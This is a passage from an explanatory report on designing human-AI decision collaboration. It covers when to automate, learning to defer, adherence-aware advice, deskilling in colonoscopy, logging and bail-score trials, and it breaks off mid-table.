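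| Noti and Chen's model | The person's first estimate in this case, and how accurate other people's estimates had been | An extra step in every case, and past forecasts with known outcomes | The model wrongly predicts that the person is more accurate |
| TeamRules | The person's past decisions, confidence and responses to advice | A period of observation for each person | Someone who needs advice but would reject it gets none |
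| AI Consult | What the clinician had written, including the diagnosis and treatment | The electronic record | The record does not reveal the error, or the threshold for a warning is too high |

Noti and Chen's model and AI Consult both wait until the person has made at least a provisional decision, so they don't have to predict what the person would do without help, as the hiring rules must. A company could copy this by asking managers for a provisional decision and keeping the tool silent when it agrees. When the tool disagrees, the company still has to estimate whether the tool or the manager is more likely to be right. Noti and Chen could learn this from past cases because they knew every outcome, but a company would face the problem of selective labels.

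AI Consult has no model of the individual clinician and applies the same thresholds to everyone. That makes it easier to introduce than TeamRules, but it cannot give fewer warnings to someone who is usually right to overrule it. By the end of the first study, the 10% of clinicians who responded best left almost no red warnings unresolved, while the 10% who responded worst had begun to get worse again. Korom and colleagues suspect that the second group had stopped paying attention. A conversation about why they ignore the warnings might help them more than different thresholds would.

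A designer who studies only the cases in which the system gives advice can also miss errors in the other cases. In the first Penda study, the outside doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final check of the treatment was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. For medical tests, the colour was not clearly related to whether there was an error. Penda could discover this because the outside doctors reviewed a random sample of all visits, including those in which the assistant had raised no concern.

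## Choosing which cases to automate and which to leave to the person

In every arrangement so far, a person made the decision. A company could instead let its tool decide some applications without a manager. Managers could no longer ignore good advice on those applications, but the company would lose anything the managers might have learned in the interviews.

The law sometimes rules out full automation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may also want a named person to answer for each decision. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) warns that accountability can become unclear when a model and a human share a decision. A designer should therefore work out the best arrangement both with and without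 automation, and compare them to see how much accuracy is lost by requiring a person to decide.

### How often people are right at each prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) propose a way to find both arrangements in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026. It applies to yes-or-no questions. Let x be the tool's calibrated estimate of the chance that the answer is "yes". V(x) is the share of cases that people get right when they see the prediction x. If the tool decided these cases itself, it would choose the likelier answer and be right in a share max{x, 1 − x} of them. The designer should therefore automate when

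V(x) < max{x, 1 − x}

and otherwise leave the decision to the person. Someone who used predictions perfectly would never fall below the automated accuracy, because she could always copy the prediction.

Here is an invented example with 100 applicants, in which both kinds of mistake cost the same.

| Predicted chance that the applicant is good (x) | Applicants | Right if the tool decides | Right if the manager decides after seeing x | V(x) | Who should decide |
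|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 28 | 70% | Manager |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 31 | 77.5% | Tool |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 85% | Tool |
| **Total** | **100** | **75** | **76** | | **79 with the split** |

The same curve shows whether to disclose exact predictions or blur them. Suppose the manager must decide every case, and the tool gives her the average prediction, 0.7, for everyone in the first two groups. With separate predictions, she gets 59 of these 80 applicants right. Blurring lowers this to 58 if V(0.7) is 72.5%, but raises it to 62 if V(0.7) is 77.5%. In general, exact predictions are better if the curve is convex, meaning that it lies below a straight line drawn between any two of its points. Blurring can help where the curve rises above such a line, as it might if confident predictions made people stop thinking for themselves.

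The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A prediction of 0.7 must lead to the same accuracy whether every case behind it has a 70% chance or half have a 60% chance and half have 80%. This assumption fails if the person and the tool have the same information. For example, if that information is enough to predict every case with certainty, but a designer blurs all the tool's predictions to 0.5, the person would still get every case right. If each case really had a 50% chance given that information, she would see the same 0.5 but get only half right.

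If the assumption holds, a company needs data only from people who always see the exact prediction. It can then predict the result of any rule for automating cases and for disclosing or blurring predictions, without testing each one.

### Testing the method on fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method by asking people whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the predictions without web access, and the researchers then calibrated them. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and giving more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning $20.

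In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the prediction. The researchers used the results to estimate V(x) and choose five policies. They then amended their analysis plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), to commit to testing these policies. In September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy.

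People in the first stage were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's prediction was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while copying it would have been right half the time. When the prediction was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by copying the AI.

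People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the prediction was 1 than when it was 0.5. This made their own judgments only slightly worse, so the reduced effort explains only a small part of the problem.

People's overconfidence in their own evidence reduced accuracy much more than their neglect of the AI did. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the neglect would raise it by only 0.1. In the two-weight formula used earlier for radiologists, where the ideal for each weight is 1, these participants gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction only 0.26 and their own evidence a little under 0.9. Both groups relied too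 little on the AI relative to themselves, but the radiologists' main error was giving its prediction too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

The table compares the accuracy predicted from the first stage with the actual results of the second.

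| Policy | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, and show people the prediction on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, and show people no prediction on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see no prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |

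The best policy, which automated statements with predictions below 0.33 or above 0.69, beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points. A prediction near 0.5 gives people very little information, so showing them the predictions on the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A statistical model that combined people's own probabilities with the AI's would have reached only 75.3%, so a more elaborate way of combining them could not have helped much either.

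The gain over full automation took a lot of human time. Under the best policy, people spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting automated statements as zero, or about 21 minutes for each additional correct answer.

When people had to make every decision, seeing predictions improved their performance by about 3.5 points. Showing the predictions as three rough levels worked as well as showing exact numbers, so a designer who has to leave every decision to people could use a simple display.

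### How far to trust the predicted results

All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the actual result, and the method correctly identified the best policies with and without automation, allowing for near-ties. It overestimated how much people gain from seeing predictions when they decide every case themselves, predicting 6.2 points when the actual gain was 3.5.

Two errors contributed to this. People without predictions did better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them, which violates the method's assumption. People who saw exact predictions did worse than in the first stage, although the policy was the same in both stages. Small changes in the experiment or its participants may explain the drop. A company should therefore rely on the curve more for ranking policies than for estimating exact gains.

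The curve still predicts much better than assuming that people's accuracy on a case never changes. Under the three-level policy, accuracy was 73% for statements in the "probably false" group and 78% for those in the "probably true" group. The curve predicted 73% and 79%. Assuming no change from the accuracy of people who saw no predictions would have given 61% and 74%.

Agarwal and colleagues also used the curve to examine whether exaggerating predictions would offset people's reluctance to follow them. A designer who assumed people would take the exaggerated predictions at face value would expect 74.7% accuracy. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% expected with unexaggerated predictions.

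Finally, they calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if it could search the web. Sol alone was right about 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best split would pass 13.9% of them to people and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with Sol's predictions to help them, accuracy would be 83.0%, which is 3.7 points below the best split. For GPT-4o, the gap on the same sample was 1.6 points. This agrees with the model by Amin and colleagues, in which a strong enough AI does better alone than with a person who double-counts shared evidence.

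The calculation assumes that people would respond to Sol's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's. It also understates Sol's accuracy, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers rechecked.

### Learning to defer

The V(x) method sorts cases by a single number, the tool's prediction. Computer scientists have developed another approach, called learning to defer, in which a model learns from all its information about a case whether to decide it or pass it to an expert. The usual objective is to minimise the average of

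If the model decides a case, the loss is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the model defers to the expert, the loss is 1 + c when the expert is wrong and c when the expert is right, where c is the penalty for deferring.

Here c is a fee for the expert's time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sets it at 0.05 in an experiment on classifying images. With that fee, the model should defer only when the expert is at least five percentage points more likely to be right. If the model has a 78% chance of being right and the expert has an 80% chance, the model should keep the case.

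A model can learn to classify cases and, at the same time, learn which ones to leave to a person. A hiring model could then be trained mainly to predict well for applicants with ordinary careers, and less so for career changers, whom a manager would judge anyway. Such a model might be less accurate alone than one trained to judge every applicant, but more accurate when combined with the manager.

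Training is difficult because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so that number can't be used to judge whether the adjustment helped. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute for the error count. They call a substitute consistent if, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best rule for the original objective.

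The term "learning to defer" comes from a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) outlines the later history. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed a consistent surrogate loss for deferring to a single expert. Other researchers extended the idea to several experts, to models that were already trained, and to experts who were not included in training. Recent work, such as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), considers experts who change over time.

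The standard methods need past cases with both the right answer and the expert's answer. They also assume that the expert will behave as before once the model starts choosing her cases, but she may not. Suppose the AI in the fact-checking experiment handled every statement it rated more than 58% likely to be true. People who knew this would expect more of the remaining statements to be false. The V(x) curve predicts that they would judge 65.3% of these correctly, compared with 61.2% if they judged them as before. Assuming unchanged behavior underestimates people's accuracy here, but it could overestimate it if a stream of difficult cases wore them out.

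### Splitting by the AI's confidence

A simpler method is to give a person every case in which the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater judged whether each sentence was accurate 50 times, searching the web each time. The researchers measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

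The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right about 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold from among those that performed best on the same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

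The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Only showing the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly raised average accuracy. People's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people even more when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong.

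This helps explain why assistance added so little in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. A person learns almost nothing from a prediction near 0.5, but the sources an uncertain AI has found may still be useful to her.

The split reached 91.3% when it used majority votes from people who saw this evidence. Practice may explain some of the improvement over 89.3%, because the assisted ratings came later and from a pool that included people who had already done the task. In a later round with more experienced raters, the split still beat the AI alone, at 90.3%, but showing evidence no longer helped. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company that copies this design should recheck both its threshold and its form of assistance as its staff improve.

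### Paying for human judgement on selected factors

A designer can also divide the work within a case. A manager might judge an applicant's motivation and leave the rest of the assessment to the tool. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which factors a person should assess when her time is limited. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking her about one factor is

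(effect on the final score)² × (variation in her judgement that the AI cannot predict).

The effect is how much the final score changes for each unit of that unpredictable variation. The size of the disagreement between the tool and the manager is a poor guide to where a person is needed. If the tool rates everyone's communication skills exactly two points too high, the company can subtract two points and doesn't need the manager. But if the tool gives everyone nearly the same mark for motivation, while managers see large differences that matter, the manager's time is well spent rating motivation.

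Tan and colleagues applied this to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and tried to predict the average score reviewers gave each paper on a ten-point scale. A language model rated ten aspects of every paper. With GPT-5-mini's ratings alone, the average error was about 0.70 points. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced it to 0.475. Human judgements on all ten aspects, without the AI, gave an error of 0.481. The three aspects were always support for the claims, originality and significance, so a fixed checklist would have worked as well as a rule that chose different aspects for each paper.

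The researchers used a language model to extract the human judgements from old reviews, so no reviewer took part in the experiment. Those reviews also contained the scores the researchers were trying to predict. When they took the judgements from one reviewer and the scores from others, selected aspects still recovered most of the benefit, but somewhat less than when both came from the same review. The experiment doesn't show that reviewers would save time or make better decisions.

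The formula also leaves out factors that rarely come up. It never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of reviews discussed. Tan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide in advance to have people assess such factors, and that people fully review a random sample of cases. They would leave the final decision to a qualified person who can see which factors nobody has checked and can ask for more assessments, so the work can be divided this way even where it can't be fully automated.

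### When the person chooses what to hand over

When someone uses an AI agent to book flights or drive a car, she decides when to hand over a task, and the agent then acts without her approval. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to design such an agent when neither the user nor the agent can tell all the cases apart. For each kind of case she can recognise, the user compares her average performance with the agent's and hands over those cases if the agent does better.

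Suppose someone uses an agent to book flights. Only the agent has data on whether fares are low or high, and only the user knows the purpose of her trip. The table below uses invented numbers to show the most she should pay.

| | Fares low | Fares high | What the user would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal trip | $100 | $200 | $150 |
| Business trip | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Agent designed for all trips | $250 | $300 | |
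| Agent designed for personal trips | $100 | $200 | |

If all four situations are equally common and losses grow with the square of the error, the first agent is the best one to run alone. But the user never uses it, because it is off by at least $100 every time, while she is always right about business trips and only $50 off on personal ones. The second agent would be terrible at booking business trips, but she uses it only for personal ones, where it is always right, so she and the agent together make no mistakes.

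A designer could try to find the second agent by repeatedly retraining the first on the trips for which people use it. Greenwood and colleagues found in simulations that this often works well, but it can stop at a design that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the example, the retraining would never start, because nobody uses the first agent. They also proved that finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general, although efficient methods exist for some cases, such as when one side sees only a few features.

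### Using the person's intended choice as data

To decide when a person should override an algorithm, Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, propose asking the person what they intend to do and using the answer as another piece of data about the case. For example, a doctor may want to admit a patient to intensive care because of signs of frailty that aren't in the records. Among patients with the same records, their rule compares the effect of admission on those the doctor would admit with its effect on those the doctor would not.

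| Patients she would admit | Patients she would not admit | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Admission helps | Admission helps | Admit, whatever she intends |
| Admission harms | Admission harms | Do not admit, whatever she intends |
| Admission helps | Admission harms | Do what she intends |
| Admission harms | Admission helps | Do the opposite of what she intends |

The first three instructions are the options in the triage rule, and the fourth is new. Stensrud and colleagues call the result a "superoptimal" regime because, on average, it does at least as well as the best rule based on records alone. It also does at least as well as the doctor's own choices.

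Estimating it does not always require a trial that records intentions. Suppose a trial finds that 80% of a certain kind of patient survive if doctors admit everyone and 70% if they admit no one. In ordinary practice, doctors admit 60% of similar patients, of whom 90% survive, and 75% of the others survive. If doctors admitted those others too, the share who survived would be

(0.80 − 0.60 × 0.90) / 0.40 = 65%.

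That is worse than their current 75%. By the same reasoning, only 67% of the patients whom doctors now admit would survive without admission. Doctors should therefore follow their intentions, which saves 84% of all patients. An algorithm based only on the trial's averages would recommend admitting everyone and save 80%.

Stensrud and colleagues use a historical example to show how the fourth instruction, to do the opposite of what the doctor intends, can make sense. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that women admitted to prestigious maternity wards were more likely to die of childbed fever. Doctors there came from autopsies with unwashed hands. Evidence that doctors should do the opposite of what they intend is therefore also a reason to find out what is going wrong.

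They applied the method to 13,011 patients whom doctors had assessed for intensive care in British hospitals. Seven-day survival was 86% in practice. It was estimated at 93% (95% confidence interval 40% to 100%) under the best rule based on records and 97% (77% to 100%) under the superoptimal rule. Both intervals include 86%, so the results do not establish that either rule would save lives.

The guarantee applies to the true best rule, but a hospital would have only an estimate of that rule. The guarantee also requires doctors to follow the instructions and to form their intentions as they did when the original data were collected. A doctor who learns that the algorithm reverses her choices for some patients may start to choose differently, and reversing her new choices could then do harm. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking her what she would have done if she had not seen the study's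 results, though she may not be able to tell.

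## Advising the same person repeatedly

So far, each piece of advice has concerned a single decision. But a tool may also advise the same person through several steps of a patient's treatment, or on hundreds of cases over a year. A plan may depend on every step, so ignoring one recommendation can spoil it. Repeated advice also affects what the person practises and learns, and so how well she decides later, with or without the tool.

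### When one ignored recommendation spoils a plan

Imagine a doctor who sees each patient twice. Her habit is to prescribe a standard drug, which helps 60 patients in 100, and to leave the dose unchanged at the second visit. A stronger drug helps 80 in 100 if she lowers the dose at the second visit, but only 20 if she doesn't. A long-acting version of the standard drug helps 66 and needs no later change.

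If the doctor always followed advice, the tool should recommend the stronger drug and then the lower dose. Suppose instead that she has a 60% chance of following each recommendation and otherwise keeps to her habit. Of 100 patients, 60 get the stronger drug, but she lowers the dose for only 36 of them.

| Advice | Patients helped if she always follows it | If she follows 90% of it | If she follows 60% of it |
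|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stronger drug, then a lower dose | 80 | 72.6 | 57.6 |
| Long-acting drug | 66 | 65.4 | 63.6 |

At 60%, the best plan does worse than no advice, and the modest plan does better than both.

This description of the doctor comes from *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). They call the chance that she follows a recommendation her adherence level, θ, and prove that for any θ between 0 and 1, advice designed without accounting for θ can be worse than no advice by an unlimited amount. In one of their examples, the ideal plan does worse than the person's habits unless she follows more than 95% of it.

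To compute better advice, the designer works backwards from the last decision, using

value of recommending an action = θ × value if she takes it + (1 − θ) × value if she keeps to her habit.

At the second visit, recommending the lower dose is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. At the first visit, the tool should therefore value the stronger drug at 56 instead of 80. The long-acting drug is worth 66, so the tool recommends it. The stronger drug becomes the better recommendation once θ passes about 77%. For problems with no fixed last step, a computer gives later outcomes less weight and repeats the calculation until the values settle.

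If the model is right, this adjusted advice never does worse than the person's habits. A designer who knows only a range for θ can protect against the worst case by using the lowest value. But if the tool assumed 60% when the true value was 90%, it would help about 65 patients instead of 73.

How much the adjustment matters depends on the person's habits. In a simulation of machine maintenance, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found that ignoring adherence lost up to 13% of the achievable value when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine, but at most 4% when the habit was to repair it after a breakdown.

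The model also assumes that whether a doctor follows one step is independent of whether they follow the next. If every doctor who accepted the stronger drug also lowered the dose, the ambitious plan would help 72 patients even at 60% adherence, and would again be best. A designer should therefore measure how often people complete a plan they have started, as well as how often they follow single recommendations.

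The doctor in this model also has no private information, so she is as likely to follow bad advice as good. When decisions don't affect one another, the best advice is therefore the same whether she follows all of it or only some. The result was different in the earlier hiring examples because managers could be more likely to comply when they were wrong.

### Recommending what people will accept

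In practice, people can reject most of an algorithm's advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations. The overrides cut profitability by 5.8% overall, though they raised profits on products in their growth stage and lowered them on products in decline.

Whether people follow advice can also depend on what the tool recommends. At Alibaba's warehouses, Sun and colleagues predicted which box sizes packers would probably reject, and changed the recommendations for those orders. Packers then rejected the advice 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

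McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, in *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a tool should recommend a second-best action for this reason. Suppose the best action is worth 80 and people accept it 30% of the time, the second-best is worth 72 and they accept it 70% of the time, and they otherwise follow a habit worth 60. Recommending the best action yields 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66 on average, while recommending the second-best yields 68.4. The case for recommending the action people are more likely to accept is stronger when their habit is worse.

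The designer can estimate habits from periods without advice, and acceptance rates from periods with it. But if months of advice have changed people's habits, records from before the advice began will be out of date.

People may also fail to learn how good the tool is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarise a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor finds out whether the tool was right only when she orders a biopsy. Even if she reasons perfectly, she may keep overruling a good tool indefinitely, because she never finds out she was wrong in the cases she doesn't test.

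### Choosing what a learner sees

An adviser can also decide what information a person uses, and so what she learns about. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that chooses which tests a doctor runs. The doctor interprets the results using her own beliefs about how much each test matters.

In their example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in predicting a patient's risk. The doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its true weight to her average squared error, whereas using it adds the square of the difference between its true weight and the weight she gives it. The first test is the most informative, but she overestimates its weight so much that using it adds 0.25 to her error, compared with 0.09 for leaving it out.

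Suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once.

| Tests she uses | Error on the first patient | Error on each later patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Second and third | 0.0925 | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |

For one or two patients, the algorithm should leave out the first test. Over three patients, the total error is 0.2725 without the test and 0.2525 with it, so teaching her is better. If the algorithm gives each successive patient less weight, it should still teach the first test as long as each patient's weight is more than 64% of the previous patient's. This threshold is higher if she learns more slowly, because she makes more mistakes while learning.

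Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm can always do as well as possible by recommending the same set of tests every time. Roughly, this is because learning about one test doesn't change the value of another, so if the algorithm should teach a test at all, it should start immediately.

That result requires the tests to be statistically independent, which medical tests often are not. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) gives the example of a doctor learning to diagnose pneumonia. If the algorithm always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures, she never learns how much weight to give oxygen saturation. She still guesses a patient's oxygen saturation from the other results, but gives that guess the wrong weight.

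For example, suppose the outcome is the sum of two test results with a correlation of 0.8, and the doctor runs only one test per patient. At first she gives both tests no weight. If she only ever sees the first test, she learns its weight but still ignores what it implies about the second, and her average squared error settles at 1. If she had learned both weights, her error would be 0.36, even with only one test per patient.

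The best policy therefore varies its recommendations at first so that she learns about several tests, then settles on the set that is most useful given what she has learned. Computer scientists call this explore-then-commit. When two tests are equally useful, as in this example, the algorithm can keep alternating. If each use of a test removes about 9% of the remaining error in its weight, and each patient counts 99% as much as the one before, alternating beats a fixed choice once the correlation exceeds about 0.23.

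In simulations with two tests, the best fixed choice led to about 8% more total error than the best policy when the correlation was 0.5, and nearly 90% more when it was 0.99. In one simulated case, the varied phase lasted for 49 patients at a correlation of 0.6 and more than 150 at 0.99. It was much shorter when the doctor could see two tests out of three.

Both models assume that the doctor runs the recommended tests and learns a test's true weight if she uses it enough. Guan and colleagues also assume that she knows how the tests are related and learns only about tests she sees directly. Their doctor finds out the true outcome for every patient, which a manager could not do for the applicants she rejects. Both models also assume that people never forget what they have learned. If people do forget, their knowledge of the other tests would fade once an algorithm settled permanently on one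 set, so the algorithm should return to the others from time to time.

### Exact instructions or general principles

A tool can state its advice as an instruction or as a principle. In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri compared the two in an online game about driving an electric car. Players decided when to stop and how much to charge, without knowing exactly how much traffic they would meet. Each stop added 30 minutes plus charging time, and running out of charge added 300 minutes.

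Precise advice was the percentage to charge. Broad advice was, for example, to charge enough for this stretch of road and the next, and players had to work out the amount themselves. Both came from the same optimal plan. Players first drove without advice, then with it, then without it again. The two studies had 90 and 400 participants, who each played seven rounds.

Precise advice improved performance most while players had it. After the advice stopped, players who had received broad advice could do better, particularly if the new routes differed substantially from the old ones. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri had predicted this from a model in which broad advice is harder to follow but makes people think about the reasons for it. In the model, the advantage of broad advice disappears if the new task is almost the same, because people can copy what they did before, or if it is so different that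 nothing they learned applies.

A company might therefore give new managers principles and use exact instructions only for urgent decisions or for tasks that nobody will have to do without help. The game measured learning over a few rounds, so it can't show how long either benefit lasts. The timing of advice can matter as well as its wording. In Noti and Chen's experiment about defendants, people's first estimates were better when they received advice only in selected cases.

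### Colonoscopies without the tool

Experienced professionals may also lose some skill when they get used to a tool. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI for spotting bowel growths. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

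| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four clinics, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

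The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so the fall in detection may have had another cause. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered detection. The largest falls were at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, and those rates might have fallen back towards their usual level anyway.

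The figures with the AI switched on fit two explanations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, so trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI exaggerate its benefit. Alternatively, something else may have lowered detection throughout those three months. That would also have lowered the rate with the AI, which was below the rate doctors had previously achieved without it.

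If the AI did cause the decline, a change in attention is a more plausible explanation than forgetting. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and probably didn't forget how to recognise adenomas within three months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when an AI was helping. In a letter responding to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other parts of the job. In their view, this becomes dangerous if the clinic doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the tool fails. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

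Later evidence doesn't settle the question. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors in Japan for three years and found that their detection without AI continued to improve. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the group examined without AI. The letter suggests that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have had more cancer to begin with.

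A much larger American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026), randomised whole veterans' hospitals to have the devices or not. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the study covered over 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 sites with the devices and 97 without, and that detection was higher with the devices whatever the doctor's skill. Doctors at the comparison sites had not been working with the study's devices, so a loss of skill from using them is unlikely to explain the gain. But the result does not show how well doctors who had used a device would do if it were switched off.

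### What to log

A company that records only average accuracy with the tool could miss all these changes. It needs at least three other measures.

| What to log | Warning sign | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| How often people follow advice they disagree with, by type of case | Compliance rises where the tool is weak, or falls where it is strong | An update changed the tool's advice |
| Accuracy on a random sample of cases where the tool was silent | Accuracy falls | The tool now leaves people harder cases |
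| Accuracy in scheduled periods without the tool | Accuracy falls while accuracy with the tool stays the same | Workload or the mix of cases changed |

The earlier example of career changers shows why the type of case matters. The manager disagrees with the tool about 60 ordinary applicants, for whom it is right 80% of the time, and 40 career changers, for whom it is right 30% of the time. Suppose she first follows it on 60% of each group, and a year later on 50% of the ordinary applicants and 75% of the career changers. She still follows it in 60% of cases overall, but if she chooses which recommendations to follow at random within each group, she now makes 46 correct decisions on average instead of 52.

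The log should also record her provisional decision, at least for a random sample of cases, because she may agree with the tool without having been influenced by its advice. It should include which version of the tool she used and, where possible, whether the tool was right.

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri suggest two measures for deciding which kinds of situations to address first. Potential is how much value people lose by following their habits instead of taking the best action. Efficiency is the share of that loss that the advice recovers. If people lose 20 points by habit and still lose 15 with advice, the efficiency is 25%. Situations with high potential and low efficiency most need better advice, while those with low potential may need none.

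van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule practice with it switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. Simulation is safer where switching the tool off would put patients at risk. A company should measure unaided performance before it introduces the tool, because it can't recover that baseline later. If it introduces the tool in some offices first, the others can show whether accuracy would have changed anyway.

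These audits need many cases. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% probability takes about 820 examinations in each period. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 each before the AI arrived and 34 unaided examinations afterwards. A clinic could detect such a fall across a large team within months, but would need years of records to detect it in one doctor. Longer periods without the tool would also help identify the cause. If accuracy recovers within a few days, the problem was probably inattention, and if it stays low, people need practice.

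## Evaluating advice in randomised trials of bail decisions

A log can show that people's decisions changed after a tool arrived, but a randomised trial is often needed to show whether the tool was the cause. American courts have run such trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that judges may see when deciding whether a defendant must pay to be released before trial.

The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. It gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of an arrest for a violent crime. A local formula turns the scores and flag into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

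### The outcomes that cash bail hides

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, and cash bail. "Release" here means a signature bond, and "misconduct" means missing a court date or getting arrested again.

A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits misconduct (a mistaken release) or by setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble if released (unneeded bail). Court records reveal only the first kind of error. If a defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, nobody learns how he would have behaved outside. Some defendants pay and go free, but their behaviour under cash bail may differ from how they would have behaved under a signature bond.

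Because of these selective labels, a court cannot calculate its judges' error rate, with or without the score.

### Measuring a difference between two unknown rates

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a trial can still measure how much the score changes the error rate if three main conditions hold.

- Chance decides whether the judge sees the score in each case, and every case could go either way.
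- The score affects the defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. The defendant therefore must not know whether the judge saw it. A judge who told a defendant that he had a high score would break this condition.
- Showing the score in one case does not affect decisions in others.

Here is an invented trial with 1,000 cases in each group, where misconduct means a new arrest.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
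|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested (mistaken release) | 150 | 130 |
| Released, no arrest | 600 | 610 |
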